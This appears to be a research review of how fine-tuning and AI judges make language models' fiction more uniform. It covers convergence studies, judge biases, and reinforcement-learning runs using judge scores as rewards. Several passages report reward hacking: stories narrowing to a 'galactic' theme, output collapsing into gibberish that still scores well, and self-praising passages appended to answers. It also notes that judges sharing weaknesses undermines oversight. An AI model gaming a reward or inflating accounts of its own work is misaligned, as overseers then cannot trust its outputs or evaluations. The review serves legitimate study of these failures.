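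The base models' answers depended heavily on how the request was worded. One request for a digit produced mostly 7s, and another favoured 1s. After SFT, all 100 wordings produced nearly the same distribution. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the answers further on the numbers that were already most likely at that point. By the end, the probability of these numbers was about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tülu 3.

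Samanta and colleagues compare this to a liquid crystallising around a seed. In their account, SFT selects one of the base model's existing distributions and makes the model use it however the request is worded. The evidence for a seed is weaker than the evidence for convergence, because they identified the seed afterwards by searching 100 base distributions for the one closest to the result. With that many candidates, one may well be fairly close by chance. For more open requests, such as a metaphor for time, they couldn't find a seed in the base model.

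In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West make the boldest claim about pretraining. They first gave the 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat to checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, at two sizes each, and collected 50 answers per prompt. After SFT, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.7 for most prompts. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers after these stages as after SFT.

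These results show that later training added little to the existing similarity. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it doesn't show how much SFT had added. A score of 0.7 is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same prompt typically scored about that much even when their ideas differed.

Fortier and colleagues therefore tried to control what a model learned during SFT. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics tested later: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The metaphors taught the model only the form "X is Y". Even so, one answer was clearly the most common for every topic except hope, where the answers varied more.

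Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image made up 48% to 92% of the 100 metaphors they later sampled. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%. They also tried food metaphors. The one for time was "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the trained model never used that image and still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

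From this, Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up suggests that this is too strong. When they repeated an implausible metaphor for time in a training set of about 1,000 examples, five to seven copies, less than 1% of the set, were enough for the model to adopt it. They tried this only for time. SFT can evidently teach a model a new favourite metaphor, although much less training is enough to reinforce one it already favours.

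The researchers' last test involved no training. When base models completed the plain line "Here is a metaphor about time", they compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the line, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. For metaphors about hope, Qwen3's most common choice was a lighthouse, at 34%.

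So the base models can produce assistant-like sameness before any SFT, but they didn't necessarily learn it from people. Current pretraining text contains a good deal of writing by assistants, and Ai2 deliberately added example instructions to Olmo 3's. A cheerful offer of help in the prompt may lead the model to imitate that writing. The most common images also depended on the prompt. When it included three example metaphors about nature, the answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. The image that a base model produced most often wasn't always the most common one after SFT.

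### Why the studies name different stages

Contrary to this evidence for an early loss, *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) concludes that DPO is responsible and SFT is not. Liu, an independent researcher, tested checkpoints from the Mistral base model to Zephyr, an assistant trained with SFT and then DPO. Each checkpoint answered each factual question ten times, and Liu measured the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. This share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

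This count includes a question only when all of the model's answers fall into one group. If SFT reduced the answers from eight groups to two, the question wouldn't count, but if DPO then reduced them from two to one, it would. The loss therefore tends to show up at whichever stage comes last. The count also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's larger test of a finished assistant, 40% of questions had a single group when answers were grouped by shared pairs of words, and 79% did when they were grouped by embeddings.

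Liu also reports entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, which can show a loss of variety short of total collapse. It fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the second drop was more than twice the first. Liu also cites work on typicality bias by Zhang and colleagues, in which diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. It seems reasonable to blame DPO for the loss of variety, at least in Zephyr.

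DPO doesn't have this effect on every model. After DPO and reinforcement learning, Tülu 3's answers fell into a single group for only 0.5% of the questions, and Parikh found that these stages moved its one-word answers slightly away from the common ones. In the Olmo 3 family, the effect of DPO differed severalfold between Think and Instruct. Knowing that a model was trained with DPO therefore helps little in predicting how much variety it will lose.

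Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Samanta and colleagues found that a model's answers stopped depending on the wording of the request, which is a loss of variety across prompts. Liu measured variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. *Narrative Flattening* measured both on the same checkpoints. Variety across stories fell more at SFT, while variety among continuations of the same story fell more at DPO. A model could easily settle on one voice during SFT and on one way of continuing each story during DPO.

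How much variety a stage removes also depends on how much the earlier stages left. DPO will look harmless if SFT has already removed most of the variety, even if DPO would remove a lot from a more varied model. Comparing SFT with the base model overstates the loss, because the base model's variety includes rambling, errors and text that doesn't answer the request. SFT removes these too, and few studies of creative writing separate them from the variety a reader would miss.

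Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much AI judges could have directly reduced variety. The Instruct model ended with 66 points less diversity than the base model, and it lost 28 of those points during DPO and reinforcement learning, the stages where judges scored answers. The judges probably caused only part of that 28-point loss, since many of the preference pairs and most of the rewards involved no judge, although other parts of those stages could have added variety and offset some of the loss the judges caused. For the Think model, the losses and gains at the two stages cancelled out.

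These averages cover 15 tasks, only one of which was story writing, so they may understate a judge's effect on fiction. They also measure only the effect of judges that scored Olmo's own training data. The models that wrote its SFT examples had also been through preference training, and an AI judge may have helped shape the habits that Olmo learned from them.

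## What AI judges prefer in prose

An AI judge can teach a model stock phrases and plots only if it scores them above the alternatives. Researchers can't tell from training checkpoints whether it does, so they also test judges without training a model. They can take a fixed set of texts, alter one feature at a time and see how the judge's scores change, or compare its verdicts with those of human readers.

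### Pseudo-literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's GPT models rate literary quality, the news agency AFP reported in March 2026 (*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, The Star). He began with three short sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate them out of 10 for literary quality, repeating the tests many times.

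The most extreme variations were almost meaningless. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with "Photons whispering prayers". Heilig found that the models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of it, so the effect extends beyond literary taste.

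AFP's report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The starting text was also just three flat sentences about rain and a camera. Few people would call that good writing, and a judge marking for literary quality might reasonably prefer something stranger. It would be more worrying if the nonsense also beat a skilled writer's version of the same scene.

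Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. Later models may instead have been trained on the published phrases. In either case, a fair test of a new model needs new phrases.

Heilig also made the bolder claim, in August 2025, that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write fiction that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. He inferred this from the model's prose and the scores that such prose receives, but another explanation fits both. Even if no AI judge had ever graded its stories, a model that had learned to associate strange metaphors with literature would write them when asked for literary prose and give them high scores when asked to grade.

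In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. This would be true whether people, a program or an AI judge scored the model's fiction, so Heilig's explanation still needs evidence about the grader.

### Human readers and the name on a story

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in the study, told AFP that the nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgment, and that it wasn't clear to him that people are very different. The essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* describes a possible example among human judges. A short story won a prize for its "lyrical precision", although the essay's author found it full of nonsensical metaphors. The author suspects that a language model wrote the story, and the Commonwealth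 Foundation was investigating. One prize can't show how often human judges reward such prose.

People are more generous to obscure writing when they think a person meant something by it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that attributed the same metaphors to a "famous 20th-century poet" or to a computer program. Readers found the metaphors more meaningful and interpreted them more richly when they were attributed to the poet. As the paper's title indicates, AI judges also favour work attributed to a human.

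*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested for similar shortcuts by attaching cues to 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the better story in each pair and give a short reason. The paper's full title calls the result "unacknowledged shortcut bias", meaning that judges rely on cues without mentioning them. If so, a judge's explanation is a poor guide to why it chose a story. This matters for rubrics too, because a judge can report that a story has "emotional depth" when it was responding to something else.

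Ordinary readers may also enjoy what models write. *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*, an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in which 1,682 Americans each read one story of about 1,000 words. Three of the stories were published work by human authors, and three were by GPT-4, which used themes and narrative elements from the human ones. Readers rated GPT-4's stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. The researchers told readers the truth about who wrote the story only half the time.

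Three pairs of stories are too few to show that people generally prefer GPT-4's fiction. But the result means an AI judge that prefers a machine's story to a person's doesn't necessarily disagree with the public. Each participant read only one story, so none could notice whether GPT-4's stories resembled each other.

### How often judges agree with readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison with human taste, using votes on r/WritingPrompts. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, averaging 550 words each, and counts the story with more upvotes as the better one. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the newer story had won. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until shorter and longer winners were balanced.

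The researchers prompted general-purpose models to write an assessment of each pair and then pick a winner. AI judges often favour a text because of its position, so every judge was given each pair in both orders. The researchers also trained specialised judges on 43,827 older pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Smaller open models, without special training | 56–60% |
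| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training | 73% |
| Trained judge that explains its view first | 72% |
| Trained judge that gives only a score or a verdict | 78% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. No judge could be expected to reach 100%, because votes are a noisy measure of quality. The researchers allowed pairs with results as close as about 14 upvotes to 10. If 24 voters each tossed a coin to choose between two equally good stories, the split would be at least that uneven 54% of the time. Many pairs had much larger differences, but many of the losing stories had close to 10 votes, so the judges may have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes.

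Experts don't agree closely either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which ten experts applied pass-or-fail tests of creative writing to 48 stories, with three experts for each story. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.27 for both exposition and coherence, 0.33 for setting, 0.37 for literary devices and 0.39 for structure. If half of all verdicts were passes, two experts would have given the same verdict about 64% to 70% of the time.

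An AI judge that agreed with one of these experts on two verdicts out of three would therefore do about as well as another expert. Comparisons that leave out how often experts agree with each other can make a judge look worse than it is. The two-in-three figure isn't directly comparable with the 73% in *LitBench*, where the judges chose between two stories and had to match the combined votes of many readers.

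The Reddit stories are also the wrong material for studying some of a judge's tastes, because people presumably wrote most of them, whereas a judge in training compares a model's answers. *WritingPreferenceBench*, which *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes and partly reuses, is closer to training conditions. Its texts come from more than 20 models, and both texts in a pair are of similar length, grammatically correct and factually accurate, so a judge can't choose the winner by spotting errors or counting words. Eleven professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of practice with a shared rubric. The practice should make the evaluators more consistent, but it may also make their tastes more alike than those of ordinary readers.

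Even a precise measurement of agreement wouldn't show how a judge affects variety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the voters on 27% of pairs, and the effect on variety depends on whether those disagreements had a pattern, such as a preference for tidy endings. A less accurate judge with no consistent preferences might therefore reduce variety less than a more accurate one with a consistent bias.

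### When readers disagree

Requests for fiction often have no answer that most people prefer. To study such cases, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings of answers and choices between answers to the open-ended prompts in Infinity-Chat, with 25 people assessing each example. Their data can distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others dislike, even when both have the same average rating.

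The researchers used entropy to measure how much the 25 people disagreed when choosing between two answers. Entropy is highest when the split is as even as possible, and it was high on average. They also report that language models, reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less closely on answers that were similar in overall quality but divided the annotators.

Some of this decline would happen even with an unbiased judge. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies only half as much, it falls to 0.45, although the judge is no worse. Answers of comparable quality, by definition, vary little in quality. To show that AI judges have a special problem here, researchers would need to compare them with a person, for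 example by checking how well one annotator's ratings predict the average of the other 24.

The finding still matters for training because a developer who measures only agreement with the majority would rate a judge as perfectly accurate if it always sided with 13 annotators against 12, even though its verdicts would never reflect the preferences of the 12.

### Self-preference and predictable text

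Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher than its quality deserves. One possible cause is that the judge recognises its own work. Another is that the judge gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, and it usually finds its own writing very predictable.

Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so a preference for it is a form of typicality bias.

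A phrase can be far more predictable to one reader than to another. In a comparison by Paech and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B used the pattern "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as the human writers did. Going by frequency alone, the phrase would have about 10 more bits of surprisal under a predictor that matched human usage than under one that matched Gemma's, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A judge built from Gemma that favored predictable text would therefore score the phrase higher than a human reader with the same preference would.

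The rough comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that GPT-4 and people had a similar preference for predictable text. It can't show self-preference, because the probabilities came from models other than GPT-4.

A test of self-preference needs at least two judges. Suppose Judge A gives its own stories an average of 8 and Judge B's stories 7, while Judge B gives both sets 7.5. If human readers also rate the two sets equally, this is good evidence of self-preference in Judge A. To find out whether predictability explains it, a researcher could add stories by other authors that are as predictable to Judge A as its own. If Judge A also scored these a point higher than Judge B's stories, its preference could be explained without assuming that it recognises its own writing.

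This test would miss a preference that both judges share. Suppose both judges give 8 to stories by either judge and 6 to stories by humans, while people give all the stories 7. Neither judge favours its own stories over the other's, but both would reward a model for writing like an assistant. This shared preference could matter more for homogenisation than self-preference, because changing the judge wouldn't remove it.

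Goel and colleagues raise the same problem in the title of their paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 73% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority verdict would be right 82% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 73% of the time, and their unanimous votes make the wrong verdicts look reliable.

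The *LitBench* scores can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all scored around 70%, but two judges that each score 73% can agree with each other on anywhere from 46% to 100% of pairs, and would agree on 61% if their mistakes were unrelated. Researchers would have to compare the judges' verdicts on each pair and, ideally, look for common features in the stories that both judges wrongly preferred. Heilig's results suggest that one taste persisted across several versions of GPT-5, but those models come from a single developer.

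### How prose can be familiar and ornate

Ornate prose can be predictable, which resolves much of the apparent conflict between a preference for predictable text and a preference for phrases like "Photons whispering prayers". "His heart hammered against his ribs" is more ornate than "he was frightened", but a reader who has got as far as "hammered against his" can guess the last word. Stock literary phrases like this one are more predictable than other elaborate prose.

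The following sentences (all invented) separate the two qualities:

| | Predictable | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | It was raining, so he opened his umbrella. | It was raining, so he opened the piano. |
| Ornate | Rain wept down the glass, and his heart hammered against his ribs. | Rain audited the gutters while his heart, a bad tenant, banged on the pipes. |

A judge that rewarded only familiar text would prefer the sentences on the left, and one that rewarded only ornament would prefer those in the bottom row. Both would give high scores to the weeping rain and the hammering heart, so either could teach a model the same stock phrases. The model already writes such phrases often, so they will appear in many of the groups of answers a judge ranks.

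Heilig's most extreme sentences don't fit in the table because they barely have a meaning. Their word order is also so unlikely that they probably have high perplexity for any model, though this would need to be measured. If so, a preference for predictable text can't explain their high scores. A judge could instead be responding to the vocabulary. Words for wounds, prayers, light and the void are common in literary writing, so a text full of them may look typical of literature even if no author would combine them that way.

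Shuffling the words of the ornate, predictable sentence in the table would test this explanation. One shuffled version is "Glass hammered down the rain, and his ribs wept against his heart," which keeps the literary vocabulary but loses the sense and is much less predictable. If a judge gave both versions about the same score, it would be responding mainly to the words. If the shuffled version scored much lower, then sense or predictability mattered, and scores for the surprising but meaningful sentences could separate their effects.

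Such an experiment would need hundreds of sentences, a perplexity measurement from a base model unrelated to the judge, and human ratings of the same sentences. Some readers would probably like the weeping ribs, and if human ratings matched the judge's, the preference would not be peculiar to the judge.

### What improves agreement

Developers can train a judge on human preferences if its taste is unreliable. In *LitBench*, this raised agreement with the voters to 78%, 5 points above the best general-purpose judge and about 20 points above the smaller open ones. The specialised judges had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so suitable training data evidently matters more than size.

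The quality of that data mattered more than its quantity. Fein and colleagues also trained a small judge on much larger but less carefully filtered sets of up to about a million pairs. Without the rule that the newer story must have won, agreement levelled off at about 65%. With that rule but without balancing the lengths, it levelled off at about 70%, and the judge strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. A judge trained on human votes can therefore learn a crude preference, such as one for length, that looks like taste.

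The trained judges also did reasonably well on machine-written fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and worst for each prompt. Fein and colleagues report that the 46 crowdworkers who compared these stories consistently agreed with the judge. This task is easier than most in training, since the best and worst of 64 stories should differ more than two picked at random.

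Better instructions seem to help less. The general-purpose judges in *LitBench* already had criteria, in the most accurate of five prompts the researchers wrote by hand, and tools that rewrite prompts automatically made the results worse. *LitBench* didn't test detailed rubrics written for each story, which might do better, but its results don't suggest that describing good writing is an easy way to correct a judge's preferences.

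Asking a trained judge to explain its view before giving a verdict lowered its agreement from 78% to 72%. Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. However, the judge had learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, so it may have learned some of GPT-4.1's preferences along with the format. The largest judges that explained first reached 74%, and accuracy was still rising with size. Among the explanations the researchers analysed, those that discussed plot accompanied correct verdicts most often.

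Automatic measures have long scored a story by its overlap with a reference text. Fein and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' finding that such measures are useless for open-ended fiction. A good story about a town council will score badly if the reference is about an heir. An AI judge could instead use the reference as an example of the expected standard, but a single reference might still make stories' plots more like its own.

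Two newer approaches collect more information from people than a choice between two stories. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains judges with human critiques and tests them on benchmarks including *LitBench*. A 2025 paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues, listed in the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website, bases its rewards on edits to a text. An edit is especially informative because most of the passage stays the same. If an editor replaces only a phrase about a hammering heart, a judge can learn that the phrase was the problem, whereas a vote between whole stories leaves hundreds of possible reasons.

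Training a judge on human preferences also makes it reproduce the tastes of the people who supplied them. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, surprising humour or clever wordplay, while many losers were dry or confusing. A judge trained to predict these votes may give less reward to figurative phrases such as "whispering photons", but it could reward a twist in every story.

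## What happens when a judge's score is the training reward for fiction

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write short stories. The reward was the score from one of the judges that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. The score kept rising, but after a while the stories got worse by an outside measure. By the end, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

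A rising reward can mean stories are getting better, but it can also accompany reward hacking or narrowing. Reward hacking raises the score without improving the writing, and researchers can detect it by comparing the score with an independent opinion of the same stories. Narrowing makes stories more alike, so researchers have to compare the stories with one another to detect it. The galactic stories suggest both problems, but experiments that train models on fiction have mostly looked for hacking.

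### One theme for every prompt

The reward model in this run has 8 billion parameters and learned from people's votes, so the reward reflected human taste. Baldo and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts from the *LitBench* training set, or 102,400 stories in all.

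The researchers trained the model once with the reward model alone and once with added penalties for bad habits. They used a public benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, as a stand-in for real quality. Each version they tested wrote 96 stories, which an AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored on 22 criteria.

| Reward | Best benchmark score (out of 100) | Final benchmark score | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
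|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark score ended 4.1 points below its peak. If the late gap of 1.26 between the two runs is read as log-odds, it predicts that readers would choose a typical story from the run without penalties about 78% of the time. But GLM 5.2 ranked the run with penalties higher.

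The prediction is probably wrong, because the reward model was trained on stories posted on Reddit and was by then scoring stories unlike most of them. But the only evidence against the prediction is another model's assessment, since no readers compared stories from the two runs.

Baldo and colleagues found the galactic theme on 971 prompts held out of training. They don't explain why the reward model favoured it, but one of the penalties from the other run suggests a possible reason. It describes stories that raise the stakes to planetary or metaphysical extremes, such as one in which a sheep prevents the destruction of a continent. If high stakes won votes even slightly more often on r/WritingPrompts, many rounds of training could turn that preference into a fixed habit of raising the stakes.

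The model's reasoning changed too, although the reward model scored only the finished story. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. The model may have learned to write for that forum's readers, which is roughly what it was rewarded for.

This run connects narrowing to a reward more directly than a comparison of released models can, because the prompts, the method and the reward stayed the same while the pattern spread. It also shows that a model's writing can narrow without an AI judge, since the reward came from human votes. However, counting one word doesn't measure how much variety remained, because stories that all mention something galactic could still have different plots. The researchers didn't report how similar the 16 stories for each prompt were.

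### Penalties for what the reward model overrates

In the second run, GLM 5.2 looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to like. Every five steps it read 32 recent stories, each marked as above or below its group's average, and it could add one penalty to a list. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checked every new story against the list. The reward became

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\,n(x,y)$$

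where *r*_RM is the reward model's score for story *y* written for prompt *x*, and *n* is the number of penalties that apply. A story that scores 12 and triggers three penalties therefore gets 10.5.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 different penalties for fiction. They include penalties for sentimental epilogues, sceptics who give in after one short speech, and final twists in which a harmful act turns out to have been heroic. The penalty for twists fits the suspicion that a judge trained on Reddit votes would reward them. Several others target habits similar to the over-explained themes and neat endings that Russell and colleagues found in released models. This training may not have created those habits, because Qwen3.5 was already an assistant before the training began.

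The penalties raised the final benchmark score by 5.7 points, but GLM 5.2 both wrote them and judged the benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in a parallel experiment on counselling, but not for fiction. In the counselling experiment, where the reward model had been trained on psychologists' preferences, two other AI judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also gave higher scores to the model trained with penalties.

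The model that applies the penalties is given only one answer at a time, so it can penalise a story for cosmic stakes but not for having the same plot as a thousand others. Patterns can therefore spread before anyone writes a penalty for them. In the counselling experiment, training with the reward model alone raised the share of replies that began with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew in the same way until GLM 5.2 wrote one that explicitly covered that opening. Training objectives that reward diversity don't require anyone to identify each pattern first.

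In the counselling experiment, the researchers also tested whether a better reward model would solve the problem. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies in which the chosen reply triggered no penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counsellor against it, the outside score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new.

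These results suggest that a judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of texts is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training pushes the model toward texts that the judge gets wrong.

### A live AI judge and purple prose

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge's score directly as the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 prompts reconstructed from stories in 100 anthologies, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each new story during training. The rubric adds up to 100 points for six strengths, such as voice and character, and subtracts up to 151 for ten kinds of flaw. The whole run cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge, so a small research group could afford this kind of training.

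Each group contained five stories by the model and the human story behind the prompt. The human story didn't count toward the group's average score, but when it beat that average, training also made the model more likely to produce it, with up to 40% of the usual weight. The researchers feared that without the human story, the model's own stories would all get similar scores and learning would stall. The human stories came from 431 authors and might also have helped keep the model's output varied, but the researchers didn't test this.

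When the team optimised models for the rubric's strengths, the models wrote purple prose. The team then added a penalty of up to 20 points for overwrought or meaningless language, or too many comparisons in a row. GPT-5.4 later scored the final model on a different rubric, with the following results.

| Flaw (0 to 20, higher is worse) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 |
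| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| Unsurprising or uncreative | 8.9 | 4.5 |

The starting model's prose was already very ornate, and the final model's was only slightly less so. The penalty may have stopped training from making the prose worse, but the researchers didn't train an otherwise identical model without it.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the models that rated pseudo-literary nonsense highly in Heilig's tests, yet it evidently could mark a text down when the rubric asked specifically about purple prose. A judge might therefore recognise a flaw when the rubric names it and still reward that flaw when scoring overall quality.

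Two freelance editors or writers also rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The trained model beat the model it was trained from in 23 of 40 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 8. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. Some of the texts were wedding speeches or background sections for research, so the result isn't purely about fiction.

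The readers preferred the trained model and praised its voice and how closely it followed the prompt. They also noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions, and found some of the writing overloaded with jargon, a kind of excess the penalty was supposed to prevent.

Rajendhran and colleagues report no measure of variety across stories. Their reward penalises repeated four-word sequences and the rubric penalises predictability, but both penalties apply to each story separately. A model that told the story about abolishing Tuesdays for every prompt about clocks could avoid the predictability penalty each time, because the story itself is unusual.

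Readers who rate texts one at a time can overlook narrowing too. One reader gave the trained model's wedding speech 5 out of 5 but commented that the speeches "are generic when viewed side by side". The other reader gave it 2. The comment presumably refers to speeches by the three Qwen models in the test, so it concerns similarity between models. Even so, a text can get full marks from a reader who notices that it resembles the alternatives.

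AI judges have also provided rewards during training for other kinds of writing. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, August 2025) compares an AI judge with rewards refined by several AI agents. Because AI shaped both rewards, the comparison can't show what happens when AI preferences replace human ones. Baldo and colleagues also cite the technical report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) as an example of rewards from written rubrics. Kimi K2 judges its own answers, so if it gives higher scores to phrases it already uses, training could reinforce them.

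### High scores for unreadable text

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI judge with an ordinary reward model, mainly on Chinese writing tasks. Both had learned from preference pairs collected at Alibaba, which the researchers describe only as in-house data. Unlike the reward model, the AI judge read two texts at a time, wrote principles and a critique, and then scored each text from 0 to 10.

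To train with the judge, the researchers randomly chose one of the model's 16 answers to each prompt as a reference. Each of the other answers got a reward of +1 if the judge scored it higher than the reference and −1 if not. Both main runs started from the Qwen3-32B base model, and the table compares them with a separate fine-tuned model.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test | Average length | Length of self-explanation |
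|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | not reported | not reported |
| Trained with the reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained with the AI judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

The last column counts passages in which a model justifies or praises its own work. A story about the clock might end with a note that the opening "creates immediate emotional engagement, as requested" (an invented example). For the model trained with the reward model, these passages were more than a fifth as long as the average answer.

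Many of that model's answers also turned into unreadable gibberish during training, yet it still got the highest WritingBench score in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. The in-house test was less prone to giving bad answers high scores. Its scores came from another reward model, trained on annotated answers to the test's own prompts, and Jia and colleagues report that they agreed well with human judgments.

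The reward model that produced gibberish had been more accurate than the AI judge on in-house pairs of cultural and creative writing. It picked the preferred answer 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the AI judge. This again suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't predict how well a reward will work in training. But the experiment doesn't prove that AI judges are more robust, because the two runs also used different training algorithms.

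The starting point also seems to have mattered. When Jia and colleagues used the same reward model to train an already fine-tuned assistant, its in-house score rose from 3.31 to 3.69, and they report no collapse into gibberish. Training the same assistant with the AI judge raised its score to 3.93. In 166 human comparisons of the two resulting models, people preferred the one trained with the AI judge 28 times, preferred the other 18 times, and called 120 ties. The difference between 28 and 18 could easily be due to chance.

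The results include no measure of variety, and rewards of +1 and −1 might not protect it. These rewards limit how much a text can gain by exploiting the judge, but they also let a weak preference count as much as a strong one, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

Similar problems can appear inside a single text. To train the long-form model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), Wu, Bai and colleagues combined rewards for length and format with a reward model they had trained on manually labelled preferences. The format reward penalised repetition, because a model can otherwise reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. They used no KL penalty. Ratings on the team's own benchmark rose steadily, and the version with extra pretraining reached an Elo score of about 1,400.

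Rajendhran and colleagues later tested this model on prompts for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. In a typical output, 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines in the same story. When the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words, the median story was 10,990 words long. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had been trained to produce much longer outputs and on a different style of prompt. It repeated itself far less on two benchmarks where its answers were shorter.

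This kind of repetition is bad writing, but it isn't homogenisation in the sense used elsewhere, because a model could repeat itself within each of fifty stories that have nothing in common.

### Whether gains carry over to another judge

In most of these experiments, the researchers used a second model to check for reward hacking. This works only if the second model doesn't share the weaknesses of the judge used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues found in a March 2026 study of reasoning judges that higher scores from one AI judge can carry over to others even when the trained model got them by exploiting weaknesses the judges share.

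The gibberish that exploited the reward model also scored well on WritingBench, even though the reward model had not been trained on that benchmark's scoring. The results of Wu and colleagues have a related limitation. They built their reward model on Qwen2.5-72B and also used Qwen2.5-72B to judge their benchmark, so the reward model and the judge may well have missed the same flaws.

The evidence from Rajendhran and colleagues is stronger because it includes judges from other companies. Gemini 3 Flash provided the training reward. When GPT-5.4 scored the models on the benchmark EQ-Bench Creative, the starting model got 59.2 and the trained model got 70.3. When Claude Sonnet 5 compared stories by five models, the trained model won 58.3% of its comparisons and the starting model won 21.7%. Together with the two human readers' judgments, these results make it likely that much of the improvement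 over the starting model was real.

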